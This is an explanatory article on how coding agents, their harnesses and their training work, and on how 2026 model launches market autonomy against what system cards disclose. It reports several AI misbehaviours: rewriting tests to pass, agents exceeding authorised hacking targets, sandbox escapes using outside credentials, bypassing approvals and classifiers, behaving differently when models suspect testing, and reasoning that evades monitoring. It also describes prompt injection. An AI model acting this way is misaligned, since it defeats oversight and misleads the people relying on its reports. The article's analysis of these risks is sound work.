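# Agentic coding and tool use in frontier AI models: how they are marketed and what risks they bring

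## How a coding agent works and how it differs from a chat model

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and repeat these steps until a programming task is complete. A user types a goal, such as getting a failing test to pass, and the agent works through the project on the user's machine or a server, sometimes for hours, before reporting back. Well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A chat model only returns text in reply to a message, so a person has to act on that text for it to have any effect outside the conversation.

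*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, assistants completed code as a programmer typed. From 2022, chat assistants wrote code on request. Since 2024, agents have been able to use the file system, the command line and the web. Developers advertise this access, but it also increases the harm that attacks and mistakes can cause.

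### The loop

A language model takes in text and generates more text. The input text is its *context*, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each model has a limit on how much context it can take. The model cannot open files or run programs itself. A separate program, the *harness*, executes the model's requests, returns the results and enforces permissions.

The harness starts by assembling a context out of some general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's goal. The model continues this text. Its reply may contain a *tool call*, which is structured text requesting an action from the harness, for example:

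`{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest -q"}}`

The harness recognises the format, checks its permissions, runs the command and appends the output to the context. Then it runs the model again on the longer context. The model may produce another call, or it may produce an ordinary message with no call, in which case the loop ends and the user sees the message.

*Vibe Medicine* (2026), a paper that extends the idea from programming to biomedical research, describes the same loop: the model breaks down the task, calls tools, inspects intermediate results and revises its strategy. This description is accurate if "revises" means only that new text has entered the context and changed what the model generates next. The model itself does not change during a session, and only the context and whatever it has written to disk carry over from one pass to the next.

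### A failing test, call by call

In an invented Python project for a web shop, the function `total` in `prices.py` adds up prices and applies a discount, and a second file holds three tests of that function. One of the tests, `test_percent_discount`, fails, and the user asks the agent to fix it. A competent run might look like this.

| Step | Tool call | Result that enters the context | What a person does if the model can only chat |
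|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run `pytest -q` | 1 failed, 2 passed: `total([10, 20], 10)` gave 20, the test expects 27.0 | Runs the tests and pastes in the error |
| 2 | Read `prices.py` | `return sum(prices) - (discount or 0)` | Opens the file and pastes in the code |
| 3 | Replace that line with `return sum(prices) * (1 - discount / 100)` | File saved | Copies the new line into the file |
| 4 | Run `pytest -q` | 1 failed, 2 passed: `test_no_discount` now stops with a type error, because `discount` is `None` | Runs the tests again and pastes in the new error |
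| 5 | Change the line to `return sum(prices) * (1 - (discount or 0) / 100)` | File saved | Copies the corrected line into the file |
| 6 | Run `pytest -q` | 3 passed | Runs the tests a last time |

After step 6 the model writes a short message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The old line treated a discount of 10 as ten units of money, but the test required ten per cent. The new line in step 3 gets the percentage right but fails when a customer has no discount. A chat model given the code and the error could easily have written the same line, explained it confidently, and stopped there. The user would then have noticed the new bug only by running the other two tests. The agent caught it because the harness ran those tests and put the resulting error into the context.

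Every row of the table is a point at which a chat model stops and leaves the action to a person. In practice the person would bundle some of them, pasting code and error into one message, but each action on the machine would still be theirs. They would also have had the chance to read each line before it touched the project. In the agent's run nobody needs to have looked at anything between the request and the final message, and steps 1, 4 and 6 executed whatever code the test file happened to contain. (An agent could also have reached "3 passed" by rewriting the test, a habit that matters a good deal for how far to trust benchmark scores.)

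### What surrounds the model

An agent's *permission mode* is the setting that determines which actions it may take without asking. In the run above, a strict mode might let the agent read files freely but require approval for every edit and command, so the user would click "yes" five times in six steps. A looser mode would allow edits and ask only before the three test runs. The loosest would never ask. In GitHub Copilot, according to Maloyan and Namiot, a single line in a settings file, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, lets all tool calls run without confirmation.

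A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Unlike a permission mode, it constrains an action even after someone has approved it. Its strength depends on where the restrictions are enforced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi on its family of fully open models, describes one example. The agents practised on old software changes whose solutions were already public, so the team removed the link to the original project, blocked web search and the usual download commands, and made software install from a local copy. The team blocked access in the agents' tools rather than in the network, so an agent that wrote its own download program could still have reached the internet, though the team saw no case of this in the runs it inspected.

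Tools increasingly come from outside the harness. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data sources. According to Maloyan and Namiot, a program that supports the protocol can offer read-only resources such as files or databases, reusable instruction templates, and executable functions with a defined format for their arguments. With an MCP connection to GitHub, the largest host of software projects, the shop's agent could continue after step 6 and propose its change to the rest of the team. The tool's description is also text, written by whoever built the connection, and it goes into the context with everything else.

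*Rules files* are plain text files in a project, with names like `.cursorrules` or `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. They hold standing instructions that the harness loads when a session starts, such as which style to follow or which checks to run before finishing. A *skill* packages instructions for one kind of job. In Claude Code it is a Markdown file that sets out permitted tools, execution patterns and guidelines for behaviour. *Plugin* is a looser term for an installable extension. GitHub Copilot's plugins are TypeScript programs, while Claude Code's skills are mostly prose, so a page of English can extend what the program does.

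An agent can also start a *subagent*, a second loop with its own context that does part of the job and returns the result. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built this into *Kimi K2.5* (2026), whose "Agent Swarm" splits a complex task into sub-problems and works on them in parallel. The main agent gets the subagents' findings without filling its own context with the hundreds of pages they may have read.

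Long jobs eventually reach the context limit, and the harness then has to shorten the earlier history, a step called *context compaction*. For the long practice sessions in *K2-Horizon*, a separate model call wrote a summary after each task, under nine headings that included completed work, constraints, checks already run and known risks. Each summary drew only on the previous summary and the end of the agent's last message, so its length stayed about the same however long the session ran. *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026) describes a simpler rule for web-search agents. The harness keeps the five most recent tool results in full and replaces older ones with a note that it has omitted them. If the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens, the harness discards the whole history of tool calls and starts afresh. With either method, something the user wrote or the agent found hours ago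 can be lost, and it then stops influencing the model unless the agent reads it again.

All of these channels feed one context, which makes *prompt injection* possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

### How the training differs

Chat models and agentic models go through the same pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and diverge afterwards. Pre-training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

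Chat tuning relies mainly on judgements of the model's writing. The model writes several replies to a question, a person or a model judges which is best, and training shifts the weights towards that reply. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the model itself compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu's team describes a separate stage for chat tuning that rewards correctness, what it calls emotional intelligence, and quality on particular tasks. The team also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because a model optimised against model-written text tends to drift into verbose, formulaic prose.

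An agent's work can be judged by the results it leaves on the computer, so the unit of training data changes too. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the data must cover a whole *trajectory*, the full sequence of tool calls, observations and decisions, whereas single pairs of instruction and response were enough for chat training. The open technical reports describe using trajectories both as demonstrations for the model to imitate and as attempts to score.

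#### Demonstrations

Real users' sessions with thousands of different tools are expensive to collect and often private, so developers simulate them. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI gathered more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and had a model invent over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks that each had written success criteria. Other language models played the users, while a simulator responded to the tool calls, tracked the effects of each call and sometimes returned a failure. A judge model checked every trajectory against the criteria, and Moonshot AI trained only on those that met them.

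An agent trained only to imitate flawless runs gets no practice in recovering from mistakes. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu leaves errors in the runs it trains on but excludes them from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model therefore learns to correct the mistakes without learning to make them.

*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, focuses on long runs of work. It uses *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project. An active project accumulates thousands of them. An agent received the pull requests of 10,175 projects one at a time, in their original order, and worked on the same working copy, so each new task began from its own earlier work. A run ended after about 512,000 tokens, which took 3 to 27 tasks.

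The same team found that its agents often failed because they fixed the most visible symptom and stopped, missing a second requirement, much as in step 3 of the shop example. The team added an advisor, a separate model that could see the reference solution and the hidden tests but could not change the project. The advisor could accept the agent's next move or send it back with a hint based on evidence the agent could already see. The agent alone solved 54.1% of 168,990 tasks, and rerunning the failures with the advisor raised the total to 73.0%. Part of that gain must come from having a second try, since the team did not give the agent the same number of attempts without the advisor, but a success on the second try is still just as useful as a demonstration.

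Early versions of the *K2-Horizon* training data contained calls to undeclared tools and tool names that did not match, and the resulting model often made up tool calls. The team now checks every call against the declared list of tools and arguments. It also shuffles the names, the order of arguments and the layout of the tool list between examples, so that the model learns to read the list it is given instead of relying on one memorised format.

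#### Scored attempts

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. For coding agents, the score usually comes from running tests.

Suppose the web shop's developers had fixed the discount bug themselves years ago. The project's history would then contain a written report of the problem (an *issue*), the pull request that solved it, and the tests that came with it. A lab could restore the project to its state before the fix, give an agent the issue, and use those tests to check its work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes mining millions of pairs of issues and pull requests from GitHub for this purpose. An agent installs each old project and gets its tests to run, which is often the hard part. The team keeps the environment only if the original human fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that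 passed before. This produced 24,667 tasks for coding agents. *GLM-5* reports over 10,000 environments of the same type, drawn from thousands of projects in nine programming languages, and identifies which tests should start passing and which should keep passing. In the shop, `test_percent_discount` should start passing and `test_no_discount` should keep passing. If the reward requires both, an agent that stops after step 3 gets nothing.

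Where no tests exist, developers look for tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check. DeepSeek-AI's example is planning a three-day trip with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding an itinerary takes a long search, but a short program can check one. An agent wrote such tasks together with their tools, solutions and checking programs. The team then kept those that its model could solve at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

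Turning the scores into training takes one more step, because a bare 1 for a pass does not say how surprising the pass was. The method that most of the open reports build on, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares attempts at the same task with one another. The model makes a group of attempts, and each one receives an *advantage*:

`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

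Suppose the model tries the discount task eight times and passes twice. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A pass then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and, less strongly, makes those in the six failed attempts less likely. A pass scores higher when passes are rarer, so if only one of the eight attempts had passed, it would have scored about +2.65.

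Training assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful run as strongly as the edit that solved the problem. The difference between the two emerges only over many attempts. Training reinforces only the tokens the model itself generated. *GLM-5*, for instance, keeps tool output in the context but excludes it from the loss.

When all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *K2-Horizon* drops such groups. This is also why developers look for tasks of medium difficulty. They need many of them because, as a model improves, it starts to pass every attempt at tasks that used to be useful.

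*DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Kimi K2* subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Zhipu's *GLM-5* does divide when training mathematical and scientific reasoning, with groups of 32, but its formula for agents only subtracts the mean. Without the division, the two passes in eight would score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The ratio between the two scores is the same either way, but dividing gives more weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

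Sandbox crashes complicate this arithmetic because a crash looks like a failure but doesn't reflect the model's performance. Zhipu's team removes crashed attempts and replaces them with copies of valid ones if more than half the group is valid. The *K2-Horizon* team discards the whole group, reasoning that long runs with many tool calls crash more often, so the surviving attempts are not a fair sample.

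The distinction between chat models that learn from preferences and coding agents that learn from rewards is not absolute. *K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model in the family went through reinforcement learning in five areas, including search and tool use but not coding. The team instead used its coding tasks to produce more demonstrations, and trained the model to imitate those that passed the tests. All the open reports describe executable environments. Reinforcement learning on code is common too, but evidently not essential.

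#### How much of this is public

Even the open reports have omitted a lot. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, a January 2026 paper on training small agents, observed that synthetic data is at the core of agentic reinforcement learning in many reports, but the developers release neither the datasets nor detailed descriptions of how they made them. *K2-Horizon* fills much of that gap by providing the programs that generate its later training data, intermediate versions of the models, and the training logs.

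The scale has since grown. In 2025, Moonshot AI's system for *Kimi K2* could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the company's report on its 2026 model describes reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes. The second figure presumably counts every sandbox used throughout training, so the two are not directly comparable.

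Closed laboratories publish far less about how they train their models. Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 as the most agentic model of its Sonnet line, able to plan, use browsers and terminals, and work on its own. The announcement gives benchmark results, prices and safety findings. It discusses training only in relation to cybersecurity, which the company did not deliberately train for. It does not mention what environments the model practised in, what earned a reward, or how much it practised. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that Claude and GPT models learned to use tools in broadly the way the open reports describe, because the products do the same things and the methods are freely available.

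### Weights, harness and permissions

Developers mostly train one model for both chat and agentic work. Claude Sonnet 5 is the default model in Anthropic's free chat plan and also runs in Claude Code. In July 2026, Kimi launched its K3 model on its chat site and in its coding and office products on the same day. A year earlier, it had recommended a single version of K2 for both chat and agentic use. DeepSeek-AI combines reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning. Zhipu's team trains them one after another, then adds a final stage to restore skills that weakened during the later stages.

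"Chat model" and "coding agent" now usually refer to two products that use the same model weights but differ in other ways.

Some of the differences lie in the model's weights. Training teaches a model to produce valid tool calls, use error messages, try something else after a failure and carry on until the job is complete. A model without these dispositions does badly in any harness, as did the early *K2-Horizon* models that made up tool calls. Anthropic's early testers reported that Sonnet 5 finished complex tasks where previous Sonnet models stopped short, and that it checked its own output without being asked. This evidence is weak because it comes from selected customers in a product announcement, but the change they describe is the sort one would expect from new weights.

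A model can act only through its harness. Without tools, the same weights can only write out the line of code from step 3 for someone else to try. How much the choice of harness matters varies. DeepSeek-AI ran V3.2 in several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and the scores stayed between 72 and 74. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets tasks at the command line, the model scored 46.4 in Claude Code and 39.3 in a harness called Terminus. But it used extended reasoning in Claude Code and not in Terminus, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the harness.

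*GLM-5* reports that keeping only the five latest tool results raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 55.3% to 62.0%, with no change to the weights. *K2-Horizon* describes a harness fault that lowered a score. The software that displays tools to the model left out some fields of an airline-booking tool, and the model kept supplying `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, which looked like carelessness by the model. Fixing the display raised accuracy on a benchmark of tool calls from 74.65% to 76.98% in one evaluation. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

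These two layers are not fully separate, because models train inside harnesses and pick up their conventions. When the *K2-Horizon* team tested its merged model, it found gaps that included handling unfamiliar harness formats, and it targeted those gaps with a final round of demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning in the context while tool results arrive and drops it when the user writes a new message. Some harnesses deliver tool results as user messages, so the model may lose its earlier reasoning at every step. DeepSeek-AI recommends turning extended reasoning off in those harnesses. An agent that works well in its maker's own product may do worse in another for reasons like this, which have little to do with its programming ability.

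Permissions are the easiest layer to change and the one that training affects least. With the same weights and harness, the edit in step 3 can happen at once or wait for the user's approval, and the user can switch between the two mid-session. A model may have learned to ask before it deletes a folder, but that tendency can fail in an unusual situation. A harness that holds every deletion for approval does so regardless of what the model writes, as long as the permission check works.

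Writers often draw the line between the two ways of working in a different place. *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025) contrasts a person who prompts for code and then tests it by hand with an agent that acts and tests in an execution environment. *GLM-5* similarly contrasts a human who prompts a model to write code with agents that plan, implement and iterate by themselves. In strict permission mode, the shop example fits neither description well, because the agent runs its own tests but a person approves five of its six actions. Someone who pastes a chat model's commands into a terminal without reading them is hardly safer than someone who uses an agent with every approval switched off. How much a person checks depends on the permission mode and that person's habits, rather than on what the product is called.

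## How developers describe agentic coding to the public

Developers of coding agents repeatedly promise, in launch posts and on product pages, that people will need to check the agents' work less. For their strongest models, they also publish a *system card*, a report of their own safety and capability tests that can run to hundreds of pages. Because the same company writes all of these about the same model, comparing them shows which findings it presents to buyers and which it leaves for the few people who read the card.

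### From completion to delegation

Developers have changed how they address programmers as the tools have changed. In a 2025 conference talk that AI Engineer put online, Hou, who works on Google's programming environment Antigravity, said that new abilities in the models led to each step from autocomplete to chat and then to agents.

When Antigravity appeared in November 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted it with earlier tools, in which a chatbot answered questions from the corner of the screen. Antigravity gave agents their own workspace, with direct access to the editor, the terminal and the browser. Google Cloud later presented version 2.0 as a place to "steer, customize, and orchestrate agents". On 31 August 2026, Google (2026) described teams of agents that criticise and improve their work "over hours or days". Three days later, OpenAI told customers in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for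 its flagship model, that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

A buyer of a code-completion tool only needs to know how often its completions are useful, because the programmer sees each one. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight also needs to know what it does when the task turns out to be impossible, or when the obvious way to finish it involves a file the agent should not touch.

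### What the launch pages claim

The table lists the main claims for five models released in 2026. The claims come from Anthropic's launch post for Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's page for Astra, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google's statements in International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*, and Google's *Gemma 4*. Gemma 4 has *open weights*, so anyone can download and run it.

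| Model | Claim of rank | Claim about independent work | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (April) | The most capable open models, "byte for byte" | Suits "agentic workflows" | Free under an open licence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | "The most agentic Sonnet model yet" | Plans, uses browsers and terminals, runs autonomously | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Keeps working while it waits for a reply | $10 / $50 |
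| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Anthropic's most capable model for technical work | Works for days and coordinates over a thousand subagents | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | Google's "strongest model" | Turns one prompt into a team of agents, with /swarm | $2 / $10, doubling in December |

#### Rank

Readers can use developers' own tables to check some of their claims about how models rank. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra leads on three of the six coding tests on OpenAI's page. One of those three is OpenAI's internal test of database migrations, and on another, DeepSWE, the lead is 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Fable 5 scores higher than Astra on both versions of FrontierCode, and Anthropic's Opus 5 does so on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. OpenAI also calls Astra "the world's most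 intelligent" model, but on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, which is on the same page, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra did have a large lead in mathematics, and OpenAI put those results in the page's opening paragraph.

Rival companies also make overlapping claims to be the best. In the same week of September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, as the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Both companies could defend their wording by choosing which tests to count.

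Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. No benchmark on the page could settle that claim, and he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

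Developers made narrower claims at the November launches. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work and its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. Fable leads most rows of Anthropic's comparison table, though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. According to a note on one cybersecurity benchmark in the table, each laboratory's score is based on its own set of tasks, so the scores are not really comparable. Google says Carbon can compete with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it recommends the older Gemini 4 Argon for most software engineering. UA.News' *Google opens access to Gemini 4 Carbon and unveils agent swarm feature* repeats The Verge's caution that companies may select test results that favor their products.

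For Gemma 4, Google limits the claim by size. Seroter (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, wrote that the models "move beyond chat". But the chart at the top of Google's launch post plots scores from a chat arena, where people vote on which of two replies they prefer. The chart may well show that Gemma is good for its size, but it can't show that Gemma is a good agent. (How well advertised scores of any kind predict useful work is a separate question, which needs evidence from outside the launch pages.)

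#### Time without supervision, and numbers of agents

The advertised periods of independent work have grown quickly. Anthropic gave no duration for Sonnet 5 in June. In July it published *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story about Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In it, Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, said that Fable 5 was the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic showed a Fable 5.2 run in which more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system with drivers, storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

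The eight-day run involved more work than an overnight run, mostly because it used more agents. If a thousand agents had all worked throughout, they would have put in 192,000 agent-hours, or about 22 years of one agent working without a break. In another demonstration, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results are impressive, but each is a single success. Before expecting the same from their own project, a buyer would need to know how many such runs fail and how often a person had to step in.

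Google makes the same appeal with /swarm, which lets a user assign Gemini 4 Carbon to design and code review while other agents build and test changes in parallel. In an announcement reproduced in Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026), Google promised developers help with the most complex work "with less prompting and hand-holding". Google tested /swarm internally for five weeks before the preview.

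OpenAI focuses on how the model works while the user is away. OpenAI says that in Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits before making consequential decisions. This behaviour is learned rather than enforced by a permission mode, so it works only if the model recognises which decisions are consequential.

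#### Price

The prices in the table are hard to compare because the model processes its whole context again on every pass through the loop. If an agent makes 50 tool calls with an average context of 100,000 tokens, the model takes in 5 million tokens, most of which it has already processed. Those tokens would cost $40 at Fable 5.2's ordinary input price, or about $1 at Anthropic's price for *cache reads*, which are input that the model has processed before and the provider has stored. The actual cost is between the two because some of the text is new on each pass.

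This is why Anthropic could advertise a saving in September without changing the headline price of Fable 5.1. It cut the price of cache reads by 75% and estimated that typical workloads would cost about 25% less and highly agentic ones up to 45% less. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for a task. UA.News notes that Carbon costs less per token than its main competitors but may not cost less per finished job.

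#### Testimonials

Alberti, who said in July that he would trust Fable 5 overnight, says on OpenAI's September launch page for Astra that Astra delivers state-of-the-art performance on Cognition's internal testing benchmark and that its test reports are clearer and more concise. The two statements don't conflict, since Cognition uses models from both companies and the newer one may well have been better. But they show that a testimonial does little to help a buyer choose between the two models.

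The other endorsements vary in how informative they are. The trading firm Jane Street praises Astra's results on internal benchmarks without giving a number. Anthropic reports more specifically that, in tests by the investment firm Millennium, Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash that the firm's engineers had failed to explain for several years. Millennium can verify a diagnosis like that more easily than a general impression, but outsiders can't tell how many other problems the firm tried.

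#### Safety

Developers now include safety claims in their marketing, because few people would delegate work to an agent they expected to misbehave. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 "generally safer to use in agentic contexts" than its predecessor. OpenAI calls Astra its most *aligned* model, where aligned means doing what users and developers intend. In the first sentence of its page on Astra, OpenAI also calls it the most aligned model in the world.

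OpenAI supports this claim with a test that it built after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement on this kind of task, but OpenAI gives much less evidence for its comparison with competitors' models. Only one of the six alignment results in its table includes them. That result comes from an internal test of computer use, on tasks that OpenAI picked to provoke misbehaviour. Astra scored 2.4%, Fable 5.1 9.5% and Opus 5 11.5%, where lower is better, and the table gives no score for a Gemini model on this test.

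### One skill as a feature and as a hazard

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it and often prove that an attacker could exploit it. Attackers do the same work, so AI developers both advertise this skill and restrict it, often on the same page.

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. Seven months later it rated Astra Critical. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Much further down, the company says that the same ability creates a need for stronger safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards on the version it sells, which refuses to write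 even an exploit that only proves a flaw is real. Most customers therefore cannot buy the capability that the score measures, although OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic responds to the same tension by offering one model as two products, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, while Mythos goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers, which are separate programs that sort requests, block Fable from tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits, and that the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The article adds that vetted security teams can use Mythos 5.2 directly, and that enterprise customers without that approval can still use it through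 Claude Security, a product that scans their code for weaknesses. The harness therefore limits what these customers can use the model for.

On Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, both cybersecurity scores in the Fable 5.2 column of the benchmark table belong to Mythos 5.2. Small labels beside the scores indicate this, but a hurried buyer could miss it. One of the scores is 89.6% on a test of rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Lower on the page, Anthropic warns that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could help people create wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, and gives this as the reason for Fable's restrictions.

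Anthropic also changed which cybersecurity work it permits between June and September. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities, which was considered too risky for Fable 5, but it still may not develop exploits for them. Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity safeguards mistakenly blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that part of this drop came from the rule change, so the figure does not only reflect improvements in the classifiers' ability to tell attackers from defenders.

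Anthropic presents Sonnet 5's lack of cyber skill as reassuring. The launch post mentions the model's much weaker cyber abilities alongside its lower rate of bad behaviour. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model never produced a full working exploit.

Each developer sets its own levels and labels, and they do not form a common scale. OpenAI puts Astra in its top category. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, falls within the lower risk category of its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's page reports that Astra scored 42.4% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test. The labels alone do not show whether Astra is more dangerous or the two companies set different thresholds.

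Some critics see the warnings as publicity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a hostile commentary, compares this to the showman P. T. Barnum drawing crowds to a hidden act, and asks why Anthropic did not wait a month or two and announce the model once it was safe. The public version came with new restrictions, so the company had an ordinary engineering reason to delay the release. That reason doesn't explain the early announcement, which brought Anthropic months of attention for a product that almost nobody could use.

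Google took a similar but shorter approach, giving Carbon to cybersecurity professionals for two weeks before the general release. It also advertised that its researchers had used the model to show that two bugs in open-source software were exploitable. Developers have fewer options with open-weight models. Google can decide whether to release Gemma, but it cannot route a dangerous request to a weaker model when Gemma runs on someone else's computer.

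### The launch post beside the system card

Anthropic published a launch post and a system card with each of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. In the posts, it admits that Sonnet 5 misbehaved somewhat more often than the more capable Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5.1 can still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers that police its automatic mode. But the system cards, one for Sonnet 5 and one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, contain findings that the posts omit.

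| Model | What the launch post tells buyers | What Anthropic adds in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | It is better at refusing malicious requests | It gives in slightly more often to harmful standing instructions, or when someone else has written the start of its reply |
| Sonnet 5 | It invents fewer facts and flatters users less | It is slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising |
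| Sonnet 5 | It misbehaves less than Sonnet 4.6 in an automated audit | It remarks much more often than earlier models that it may be in a test |
| Fable 5.1 | It is better aligned than its predecessor on most measures | Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where it used to say very low |

The slight increase in moralising matters little to someone who wants a failing software test fixed, but the remarks about being tested affect how to interpret the result that Anthropic does advertise. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests will understate the rate in ordinary use. Sonnet 5 may not do this, but a buyer who reads only the post has no reason to ask whether it does.

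The same issue returned with the 5.2 models. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that a model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Both 5.2 models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic said that this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that it also relied on internal transcripts, outside tests and research into the models' inner workings. On the product page, Anthropic tells buyers that Fable 5.2 "keeps itself honest on long runs" and refers them to the system card for safety results.

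Anthropic raised its risk estimate for Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The launch post mentions that greater autonomy brings new risks and refers to a report, published the day before, on improvements to alignment and security, but it omits the increase in the risk estimate. Readers of the post correctly learn that the model improved on its predecessor, but they could easily conclude that Anthropic was less worried than before.

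Developers also disclose some weaknesses. In the same post, Anthropic admits that its automated audit gives it less visibility into very long tasks and settings with many agents. Two months later, it advertised Fable 5.2 for these same conditions. OpenAI discloses on Astra's launch page that, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This matters for one of the safeguards described on the page, a system of classifiers that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and stops unauthorised work. The disclosure appears far below OpenAI's claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world.

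Companies also edit these documents after launch. Anthropic replaced a chart in the Sonnet 5 post on launch day because the original used a simpler method that understated the model's score. In August it made the model's introductory price permanent and updated the figures in the text. The post's changelog records both edits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a similar log, added two days after launch, which notes, among other things, that an earlier version described the safeguards on frontier AI development in their original form.

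In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a commentator had objected that those safeguards acted without telling the user, so an AI researcher could not know whether Fable was helping as well as it could or holding back. Someone using a coding agent to debug a training program would not know whether a poor answer came from a hard problem, a weak model or a deliberate restriction.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, calls the Fable 5 card unusually candid about how the agent behaves when unsupervised. The card, published the day the model went on sale, includes five transcripts of failures from Anthropic's own use of the model. flyingpenguin was less favourable and found the 319-page card more consistent than the earlier Mythos card but bloated.

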